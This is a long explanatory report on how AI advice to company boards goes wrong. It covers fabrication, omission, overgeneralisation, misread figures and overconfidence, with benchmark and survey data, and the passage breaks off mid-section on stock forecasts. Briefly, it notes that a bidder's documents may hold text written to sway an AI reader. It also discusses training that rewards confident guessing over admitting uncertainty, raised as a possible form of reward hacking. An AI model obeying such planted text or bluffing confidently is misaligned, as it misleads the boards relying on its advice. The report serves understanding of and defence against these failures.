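# How AI advice to boards fails, and how to find the decisions where failure would matter most

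## What counts as an AI advisory system, and how does its advice reach a board?

An AI advisory system is software that uses a language model or a predictive model to inform or recommend a decision that people then make. Here, those people are members of governing bodies, usually called "boards" for short, which are groups with formal authority over an organisation, such as company boards, charity trustees, local councils and public committees. Some boards now use these systems openly, while others receive advice from one without knowing it.

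A board decides certain questions itself, such as whom to appoint as chief executive or whether to buy a competitor. It also approves managers' proposals, such as a budget, and monitors the organisation's performance and risks. Most members do not run the organisation day to day. Non-executive directors typically meet only a few times a year and often sit on several boards, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on a business school's interviews with more than 50 chairs, vice chairs and committee heads. So they work from a board pack, the set of papers that staff send out before a meeting. DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz point out in *Using AI in the Boardroom* that a board gets nearly all its information from the management team whose work it has to judge. Anything that distorts the papers can therefore distort the board's decision.

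### Text and numbers

A language model answers a request by producing text one fragment at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude all run on language models. Given a board pack, a language model can produce a summary, a list of questions for management or the case against a merger. Surveys of directors usually ask about "generative AI", which Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) defines as software that generates new content when a user prompts it. For boards, that mostly means language models.

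A predictive model produces a score or a forecast, such as a borrower's chance of default or next year's sales. It fits a statistical relationship to past records and applies it to a new case. Many organisations used such models long before chatbots existed, and the models' output tends to reach the board as a figure in someone's report.

A board can receive a forecast and a summary together. DeNicola and colleagues describe systems that combine economic indicators with a company's own performance figures to produce baseline, best-case and worst-case forecasts, and a language model can easily write the paragraph that explains them. Forecasts and summaries need different checks. A director can compare a summary with the original paper the same evening, but can't compare a forecast of next year's sales with the actual figures yet, so the board has to examine the data and assumptions behind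 the forecast instead.

### A member's own chatbot

The advice path is the series of steps from source documents, through the AI system, staff and papers, to the board's decision. In the shortest version, a single board member uploads the board pack or pastes in parts of it, asks for a summary or for questions to raise, reads the answer and goes to the meeting with a view. Colleagues hear the member's question but do not see the prompt or output that led to it.

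A Swiss chair whom INSEAD Knowledge calls Alexander runs his board materials through ChatGPT to generate questions and options for discussion. OnBoard (2026), a company that sells board software, surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 54% of the directors who use AI use it to summarise board books and other documents. Across all respondents, 58% had used ChatGPT for board work and 53% had used Copilot, while 5% had used AI that comes with board-management software. Most used two or more tools. Two board members can therefore come to a meeting having read different summaries of the same paper.

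DeNicola and colleagues hope that this kind of use will make boards less dependent on management, because directors can query market data and other companies' public disclosures themselves. One chair in the INSEAD interviews doubted this, asking how AI could foster independence if it learned only from management's data. Both seem right, because the effect depends on the chatbot's sources. Searching competitors' filings may give a director new information, while a summary of the board pack is still management's account of events.

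### Papers that staff or consultants write with AI

Here the AI system contributes well before any director is involved. An analyst asks a language model to draft a board paper's section on competitors, or takes a demand forecast from a predictive model. A manager edits the draft, an executive approves it, the company secretary adds it to the board pack, and the board reads a finished paper with the executive's name on it. The paper may not show directors which paragraphs a model generated and which the analyst wrote. If a consulting firm prepared it, the company's own executives may not know either.

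Using AI to prepare board materials is already ordinary practice. DeNicola and colleagues report that management teams use it to produce these materials from company data, external filings, analyst reports and news. Half of the respondents to the OnBoard survey named faster preparation of board materials as a benefit of AI, making it the most commonly named benefit. When Deloitte asked companies about their boards' use of AI, some comments suggested that the reported use was actually by managers or governance staff preparing papers.

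A board may therefore be taking AI advice at every meeting even if its members have never used a chatbot. They also have less reason to be on guard. People who ask ChatGPT a question know to be a little wary of the answer, but board members will trust a paper from the finance director as much as they trust the finance director.

### A tool for the whole board

A board can also adopt a system together. Somebody chooses the product and connects it to the board's papers, and every member sees the same output before or during the meeting. Sometimes the chair simply uses a chatbot with the board's consent. An Austrian chair in the INSEAD interviews asked a language model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board conclude that the deal exceeded its appetite for risk. A Dutch chair had Claude re-examine four conclusions her board had reached. The output supported three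 of them, and the board went back to debate the fourth. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that a director at one company that makes many acquisitions has AI generate the argument against every deal.

Everyone at the table knows where this advice came from and can question it, but a mistake also reaches everyone at once. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors lean heavily on a tool few of them understand. A Finnish chair's experience shows how that might start. He used ChatGPT to review the outcomes of a two-day strategy retreat. Its recommendations matched the board's, and the board grew more confident. If the model worked mainly from the board's own account of the retreat, the match was weak evidence that the strategy was good.

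### Error, failure and impact

In a case described by INSEAD Knowledge, a board approved a health and safety plan based on surveys that covered the firm's employees but not its contractors. Incident rates then fell among employees and rose at contractor sites, which had not received the same attention.

The missing contractors were the error, a defect in the advice. The failure came when the error passed through the advice path to the decision, and the board approved the plan without anyone noticing the gap. The impact was the rise in incidents. All of this can happen without AI, but a chatbot summarising those surveys would have reproduced the same gap.

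An error need not become a failure. In the contractor case, a director asking "did we survey the contractors?" might have been enough to prevent one. Some failures are harmless, such as a wrong job title that goes uncorrected from a board paper into the minutes. The errors worth looking for are material, meaning that a reasonable board might have decided otherwise had it known about them. The worst of these are also silent, meaning that they reach the decision without any warning or request for review. The contractor gap appears to have been both material and silent.

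Advice also differs from automated action. A bank's credit model takes automated action when it rejects a loan application with no human involved, but it gives advice when its forecast of defaults appears in a paper for the board's risk committee. With advice, at least one person makes a judgement before an error has any effect. That person can catch the error, but may also accept it without checking.

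### How many directors use it

In a survey of 104 directors of US public companies by the magazine Corporate Board Member and the Diligent Institute, 82% had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. The magazine's report, *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, adds that 54% said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI, while 6% said it had a formal policy specific to the board. Diligent published the same results as its Director Confidence Index for June 2026, in Nolen's *Board AI use rises* (2026).

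A Deloitte survey published in July 2026 gives a very different picture. In March and April, Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies. Asked whether the board or its committees had used AI to prepare for or run meetings, 71% of public-company respondents did not know. Nearly half (47%) said their company does not expressly support such use, 25% said it permits AI but provides no standard tools, and 8% said approved tools are available. About half (51%) had no board-specific policy. More companies had rules on confidentiality (28%) than on checking accuracy (8%).

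Another figure comes from PwC, which runs a long-standing annual survey of directors. The results look hard to reconcile because different groups answered different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | Finding on use |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Board Member | 104 US public-company directors | 82% had used generative AI in their board work in the past six months |
| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, directors among them | 92% of the directors had used AI for board work in the past six months |
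| PwC | Directors (556 answered the question in 2025) | 40% use AI in their oversight role in 2026, up from 35% |
| Deloitte | Mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers; 73 public-company answers | 71% unsure whether the board or its committees had used AI for meetings |

The directors in the 82% figure were describing their own habits, while Deloitte's respondents were describing what other people had done, often on devices the company does not control. Both results can be true, and if they are, many of the officials who organise a board's work cannot see how its members prepare. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards’ Use of AI* (2026) describes the Deloitte respondents as directors, which makes company secretaries' lack of knowledge look like the directors' own.

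Question wording explains much of the rest. A director who once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical term has used generative AI for board work, but may well not say that the board uses AI in its oversight role, which is closer to what PwC asked. Commercial interest may also matter, since Diligent and OnBoard both sell software to boards and OnBoard's report ends with a pitch for its own AI product. Their numbers aren't necessarily wrong, but people who answer a software company's survey may be keener on software than most. The samples are also small. With 104 respondents, chance could move the 82% by about seven points either way, even if the directors were picked at random.

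Directors' answers about one another are even less clear. In the Corporate Board Member survey, 49% had heard of board members using consumer AI tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case where board materials had been put into a tool outside the approved environment. Directors may be asking the consumer tools only general questions, or they may not be asking each other about it.

Judging by these surveys, most directors of US public companies have now tried generative AI for board work, but far fewer boards have adopted it collectively. None of the surveys measures how many board papers contain text or forecasts from an AI system. That number may matter more than any in the table, but directors could not supply it if asked.

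### Lloyds, Aiden Insight and SKAI

A few organisations have given an AI system a recognised place in the boardroom. In April 2026 *The Times* reported that Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed firms, to do so. According to Quinn's *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, the software firm Board Intelligence built the system, which has access to confidential board material. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas, analyse papers before meetings and look for bias in their own decisions. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* treats the system as an official part of the bank's board operations. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, described it more modestly, telling Retail Banker International that Lloyds was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions.

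Aiden Insight, developed by the technology company G42, has a more formal role. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed it as a non-voting board observer in early 2024, and it analyses the board's discussions in real time. INSEAD Knowledge notes that the minutes record its contributions. The board therefore has at least some record of the system's advice, which it would not have if a member consulted a chatbot privately.

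SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) is an AI system with a vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, rail and energy businesses. The fund announced SKAI in October 2025 as an independent digital member of its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) says that the system runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, in a closed computing environment, and that it analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's list of board members at the end of 2025 includes SKAI alongside the prime minister, who chairs the board, and four independent directors. *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, published by the prime minister's office, reports that SKAI's first meeting covered the fund's results for nine months of the year.

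SKAI advises the human board members through its analysis, but it also takes part in decisions by voting. Its one vote settles a matter only if the human members are closely split. An earlier case suggests that an AI's formal title may overstate its role. In 2014 the investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an algorithm a board seat and full voting power on investments, but INSEAD Knowledge says that in practice the algorithm produced recommendations for human directors to weigh. The chief executive of SKAI's fund said that it "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, but it is not clear how much its votes have affected decisions.

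The legal position is also unsettled. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, and that SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. A legal commentary on Mondaq raises the question of whether the appointment exposes the board's decisions to challenge. Under Kazakh company law, a board member who missed the meeting or voted against a decision can contest it in court if the board breached the required procedures. A shareholder can also sue if an unlawful decision harms the company's interests or the shareholder's own. On 11 November 2026, the authorities detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that a successor took over on 1 December and that the president has given officials a month to propose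 reforms to the fund.

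## What errors of fact, omission and reasoning do these systems make?

A director's own chatbot, an analyst's drafting tool and an AI system with a seat on the board can all make the same mistakes, because they run on the same kinds of model. A reference to a report that doesn't exist is easy to confirm once a reader becomes suspicious, but a condition missing from a summary is much harder to find. Most measurements of these mistakes come from medicine, law, news and data analysis, where people also use AI to condense long documents for decision-makers. The exact rates for board papers will differ, so these measurements are a rough guide.

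### Invented facts and references

Fabrication, often called hallucination, is output that states as fact something with no basis in the sources or the world. It results from how language models produce text. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on using these models for business strategy, says their output leans towards the patterns most frequent in the training data. A board paper's section on competitors usually gives a market size, a growth rate and the name of a research firm. A model drafting such a section may supply all three without any research to draw on, partly because training tends to reward a guess over "I don't know".

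The risk of factual error is greatest when a model answers from memory. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests models on difficult factual questions from business, law, health and other fields. Of the questions a model fails to get right, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67 after subtracting wrong answers. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is still more than half of those it failed to get right.

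Models can do much better when given the relevant documents. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* sets legal tasks, such as reporting on how a change of control would affect a takeover target's contracts. It checks each report against the source documents and counts the fabrications that would materially mislead a reader. The best systems produce 0.03 of these per task, or about one in every 33 tasks. But Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, also among the top fifteen systems, produces 1.68 per task. It meets 96% of the grading criteria, the most of the fifteen, so a reader who judged its reports by their coverage would think they were excellent.

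Invented references are a particular problem because a reference makes a claim look verified. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited. They counted an address as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy from any date. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses counted as invented.

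Two of the ten systems were "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. An analyst might well choose one for a board paper. Together they invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited (13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's), against 4.8% for the simpler search tools. Google's agent also gave the most citations, about 113 per question, so a long list of references doesn't show that the research was careful. Most of the ten were 2025 models, and the problem can be fixed. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links, dead addresses fell below 1% of the total.

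### Real sources that do not support the claim

An AI search tool may cite a real page on the right topic that does not support the claim it is cited for. The tool finds pages on the topic, and the model then writes a sentence and attaches one of them as its source. For example, a board paper might state that customers across the sector are switching suppliers less often, and cite a regulator's report that covers only household customers. A director who clicks on the link sees a respectable report with a relevant title and may not check whether it supports the claim.

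The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC found many errors of this kind in AI answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that about 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. Some 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing.

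The 31% includes answers with missing attributions as well as misleading or incorrect ones, so it overstates how often a cited source failed to support a claim. The assistants are also more than a year old. Even so, it seems well worth a director's time to check a few important citations by reading the cited passages. A document from a bidder, supplier or other interested party may contain text written to sway the AI system that reads it.

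### Missing facts and dropped caveats

An omission is an available fact, caveat or option that matters to the decision but is missing from the output. A model summarising a board pack often has no information about the board's concerns or what the board will vote on. It therefore has to infer what is important from the text, where a vital condition may take up half a sentence on page 140.

A finance paper might forecast that the company will meet the terms of its bank loans next year, provided that it sells a warehouse by March. A summary might include the forecast but omit the sale it depends on. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs describe this general problem in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026). The source can support everything in a summary that still omits a decision, qualification, quantity or condition the reader needed. Experts who reviewed AI answers about research papers for *An Expert Schema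 for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that some ignored one or more of the papers entirely. Another answer left out the main limitation of a method, which caused all the method's other computational problems.

Current models are far better at avoiding false statements than at being complete. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can answer questions by combining information from long, fragmented medical records. On the harder questions, the best accuracy score is 98.9%, while the best completeness score, from a different model, is 64.8%. At most 43.9% of a model's answers are both complete and free of claims that contradict the record. A model can avoid contradicting its sources by writing less, so a board that chose a tool on accuracy alone might get one that leaves out more.

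On the legal tasks, the top system meets 94.4% of the individual criteria, but only 20.8% of its reports meet every criterion without a material fabrication, averaged over three AI judges. That system rarely fabricates, so most of the other reports must have failed because they missed at least one criterion. Even one omission can be serious, for example if a report misses the contract that lets a key supplier leave after a merger.

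Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives a similar result for questions about real professional documents, where the best model meets all the criteria on 33.4% of tasks. That figure understates how well models would do in everyday use, because the test includes only questions that at least two leading models had failed.

Models do better with narrower questions. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests reasoning over long documents of up to roughly 75,000 words, is 88.7%. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison, but "what does the loan forecast depend on?" should be a safer request than "summarise the finance paper", because the director has told the model what matters. This works only if the director already suspects that the forecast depends on something.

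### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions in a summary are harder to catch than false figures, which a director can look up. If the summary leaves out a condition, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. The director has to read the original paper, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary, or know enough about the business to expect the condition.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that omissions are now the most common failure found in evaluations of AI-written summaries of medical records. Their software learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. It predicts which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have included and flags any that the AI summary doesn't cover. Few boards have a comparable archive of good summaries, and what mattered in last year's board papers may not matter this year.

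Asking a second AI system whether anything is missing works badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. AI judges then scored each flawed copy and its accurate twin. Across eight judge designs, the flawed copy got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

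The AI judges did better when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts in the consultation transcript and then look for each one in the note, instead of searching for omissions directly. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both missed most of the notes with omissions, so a clean result from such a check is weak evidence that a summary is complete.

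Karkehabadi and colleagues tried a more indirect way to detect omissions from meeting summaries. They changed one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the existing summary. The probability should fall if the summary includes the fact and change little if it doesn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored up to 0.825 at distinguishing the two cases, against 0.64 for the best alternative they tested. Its score dropped to about 0.6 once they allowed for wording changes that didn't affect the meaning. Somebody must also choose which fact to test, so the method cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought of.

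The evidence is mixed on whether people find omissions harder to spot than errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot. But Fox and colleagues point to an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Those physicians were working in their own field, so a director who has read only a summary of an unfamiliar subject is probably less likely to notice a gap, though nobody seems to have tested this with directors. According to Bolton (2026), in *Using AI on board papers*, the Australian Institute of Company Directors tells directors not to rely on AI summaries in place of their own review of the papers. That advice fits the evidence when the board must make a decision on the paper.

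### Findings stated too broadly

A summary can report a finding without its limits, because qualifiers are easy to cut when a model shortens a text. A paper might report that a new shift pattern reduced overtime by 12% in a three-month pilot at two sites. If the summary states that the new shift pattern reduces overtime, the board may approve it for forty sites. Every word of the summary has some support in the paper, but the summary presents a past result from two sites as a general fact.

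*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original research texts. Three of the ten models tested overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain a broad generalisation. Most models still overgeneralised when the prompt asked for accuracy, so asking a chatbot to be accurate is a weak safeguard. A director could instead ask it to state the sample, period and conditions for every finding, then check a few against the paper.

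People also drop qualifiers. When Fox and colleagues audited notes that clinicians had written themselves, they found cases where "I think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. An analyst, a model and an executive may each shorten a board paper in turn, and each can remove another qualifier.

### Wrong figures, units and periods

AI agents can now run code to do calculations, so their arithmetic is often right. Errors usually start earlier, when the model misinterprets a figure. It might read a column in thousands of pounds as pounds, compare six months of revenue with twelve months of costs, or use operating profit before one-off charges when the rest of the paper uses profit after them.

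Artificial Analysis tests models with 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, including financial models and government spending reports. Each model attempts every question five times. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) examines 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and kept to it. The typical model overrode the evidence in the documents with a general assumption in 43% of its failures, and misread a specialist term in 38%.

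The best model on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, has an average success rate of 71.3% on a single attempt. To catch most of its errors, someone has to trace the number back to its row and column and confirm the unit and period, because redoing the calculation will not reveal them.

### Outdated information

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date and has no information about later events unless it can search for them. Even then, the search may return an old page. Inside an organisation, the tool may find both last year's and this year's risk policy in the document store and quote the wrong one. The quotation looks normal because it comes from a real company document.

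The EBU study found major accuracy problems in 20% of answers. This category includes both outdated information and invented details, but the published summary gives no separate rate for either. Rao and colleagues found that about 65% of the dead links cited by OpenAI's research agent had once been real pages, which suggests that the agent was using a partly out-of-date index of the web. Outdated information is harder to notice when the page is still online, because a superseded tax threshold, unlike a dead link, gives the reader no sign that anything is wrong.

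### Different answers to the same question

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. One different choice near the start can lead to a different argument and conclusion. An agent that searches for information may also open different files on each attempt. Two directors who give the same tool the same paper and question can therefore get different valuations of the same acquisition.

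The spreadsheet test measures this directly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the current leader, gets 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts. Inkling 2 Mini gets 91.3% right at least once in five attempts but averages 71% per attempt. An older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 81% right at least once but only 41% right every time.

A board normally sees only one attempt, and it cannot tell from a polished paper whether a second attempt would have produced a different number. Running an important question several times is a simple precaution. Somebody needs to work out the reason for any differences, but matching answers can still be wrong, because the model may have misread the same column in the same way every time.

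### Which errors have become rarer

Fabrication has fallen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test of factual recall in November 2025, even the best models had a net score only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the best score is 67, on a revised set of questions that most models find harder. In OpenAI's own tests, the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for the previous model to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Those two rates deserve some caution, because Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI changed them to 9.4% and 2% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers also told her that the company's technical documentation gives barely any details of the test.

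AI systems have improved less at analysing figures. The best score for answering a spreadsheet question correctly on all five attempts rose from 54% in August 2026 to 62.5% now. Long documents also seem to be less of a problem than they were, judging by today's best scores on questions about them. *Context Rot*, published by the software vendor Chroma, found that 18 models, including the leading ones of mid-2025, became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. No one has rerun the same test on current models.

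Omission has been harder to reduce. There is no good year-by-year data on it, but in the medical results, models almost never contradict the record yet leave out something important in over a third of their answers. In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. The 2026 tests do not score overgeneralisation separately, so it is hard to know whether that has changed.

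This shift could make AI advice harder to supervise even as the advice improves. An invented company or an absurd figure makes a reader suspicious of the whole paper. As such errors become rare, directors will get fewer of these warnings, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be hard to notice.

### Forecasts that predict the wrong thing

Predictive models can also go wrong when they are trained on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. An organisation uses a proxy when it has no past records of the outcome it wants to predict, which is often the case.

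Suppose a board wants to spend its safety budget where serious accidents are most likely. The company has records of reported incidents, so its model predicts those. Sites where conscientious managers report every near miss come out as the most dangerous, while sites where people keep quiet look safe. The model may predict reports very accurately and still lead the board to spend the money at the wrong sites.

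*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found an error in a model that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The model used each patient's predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the model underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

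An accuracy figure in a board paper compares the model's predictions with the proxy, so it will not show whether the proxy is a bad one. Directors would learn more by asking exactly what the model predicts and how that could differ from what they care about.

### Forecasts for conditions that have changed

A predictive model is also reliable only while the patterns in its training data still hold. A lender might train a model on data from ten years of low interest rates. At 2%, a customer with an interest-only loan of £200,000 pays about £333 a month. At 6%, the same customer pays £1,000. The training data has no examples of people with that income whose payments tripled, so if the customer's income and payment record look the same as before, the model gives the same low risk of default.

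A board's own decision can cause the change. Directors often want a forecast because they are considering something new, such as entering another country or raising prices well above their previous range. The company's records then describe the situation that the decision would end. A sales model trained on price changes of 2% or 3% will produce an exact-looking figure for a rise of 20%, but the figure depends on the assumption that customers' response grows in proportion to the price increase.

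Testing the model on records from the old conditions won't reveal the problem. The lender's model could pass every such test and go into the risk committee's paper with an excellent accuracy score. The error would show up only when customers began to miss payments, perhaps a year after the board had set its lending limits.

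## When do these systems sound surer than they should?

Suppose a board paper gives a 90% chance that a new depot will open by June, and the depot opens in August. The forecast may still have been sound, because one in ten forecasts made at 90% should fail. Judging it requires a set of forecasts and a record of how each turned out.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only half of those days, the forecaster is overconfident.

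### Measuring calibration

The simplest way to check for overconfidence is to group forecasts by stated confidence and count how many were right. Of 20 forecasts made at 90% confidence, two should be wrong on average. If the real hit rate is 70%, the average is six. With so few forecasts, luck can affect the count. A well-calibrated forecaster would get four or more wrong about 13% of the time, but six or more only about 1% of the time.

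The Brier score puts all the forecasts on one scale, whatever their confidence level:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for forecast i, and yᵢ is 1 if the forecast proved right and 0 if it proved wrong. A lower score is better. A forecast made at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it comes true and 0.81 if it fails. Twenty such forecasts score 0.09 if two fail and 0.25 if six fail, the same as answering 50% every time. With six failures, stating 70% for all 20 would have scored 0.21.

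Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives every project the company's average chance of finishing on time may be well calibrated, but the board won't know which projects are in trouble. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the forecasts separate projects that finish on time from those that don't.

Forecasts of amounts, such as revenue or building costs, often come as a range. Coverage measures how often the true value falls inside the range. Ranges stated with 90% confidence should contain the true value nine times out of ten. If they contain it less often, they are too narrow.

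### Internal probability, stated confidence and prose

A director could judge an AI system's confidence by the model's internal probabilities, the figure it gives when asked how sure it is, or the assured tone of its prose.

A model's internal probabilities can be quite well calibrated. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after the initial training on text, and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. But chatbots don't normally display these probabilities, which apply to fragments of text rather than to whole claims. The model assigns separate probabilities to "profit will rise" and "earnings will grow", even though they make much the same claim.

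A director can ask an AI system how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score (lower is better) at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had one minute per question. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

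Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models consistently did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so a board tool that runs on a small model to save money may give much less reliable percentages.

An AI system's tone is a poor substitute for a numerical estimate of its confidence. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 142 factual questions. About 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Wrong answers did contain hedges more often than right ones (25% against 11%), but a reader given one of each and relying on the hedging would pick out the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

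Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" without the chief's name. About a third of the responses were requests for clarification or refusals. The rest were guessed answers, and 52% of those were wrong. Fewer than 6% of the answers mentioned the missing detail or the assumption that filled the gap. A director who asks for "last year's margin" in a group with five divisions could likewise get a guess that doesn't mention the ambiguity.

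These five models are weaker than the ones most directors use, and they were told to answer concisely, which probably discouraged hedging. Staff drafting board papers often ask for concise answers too.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. On such an exam, guessing a stranger's birthday scores better on average than answering "I don't know", even though the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Developers select and tune their models partly by scores on tests like this, so the models keep guessing. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

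OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of a research paper, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

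The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, answering gains points on average only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models scored below zero with the equivalent of a 3-point or a 9-point penalty, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with the 9-point penalty means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, although it was instructed to answer only when more than 90% confident.

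Incentives may be only part of the explanation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but includes no experiment to separate them. If inability is the main cause, connecting the model to better sources should help a lot. The people who rate answers during training could also contribute, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

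Some newer models decline to answer much more often. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, the website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 4's rate is 4%, although the questions have changed since those results. The test's net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so it still rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz, but a board asking whether the company is about to break the terms of its loans needs a much higher one.

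### Stock forecasts that were too optimistic and too narrow

Board papers are full of forecasts of amounts, which quizzes don't test. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o past stock returns and asked it to predict the next ones. They left out company names to stop the model from recalling how particular shares had performed.

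One experiment gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for each stock in 1,283 past contests, in which people had ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the following week. GPT-4o extrapolated recent trends, weighting the latest week more than ten times as heavily as the week before, while people weighted it about three times as heavily. Returns over such short periods tend to reverse, so the stocks GPT-4o ranked highly tended to do worse.

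Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in much the same way when asked about the whole market. GPT-4o did too when Chen and colleagues relabelled the stock returns as changes in company cash flows. Extrapolation may be sensible for real cash flows, which can follow a trend for years, but GPT-4o seems to have extrapolated regardless of the label.

The researchers tested calibration on about 500 cases, each with up to ten years of monthly returns for one stock. They asked for next month's expected return and for low and high figures that should bracket the actual return 80% of the time.

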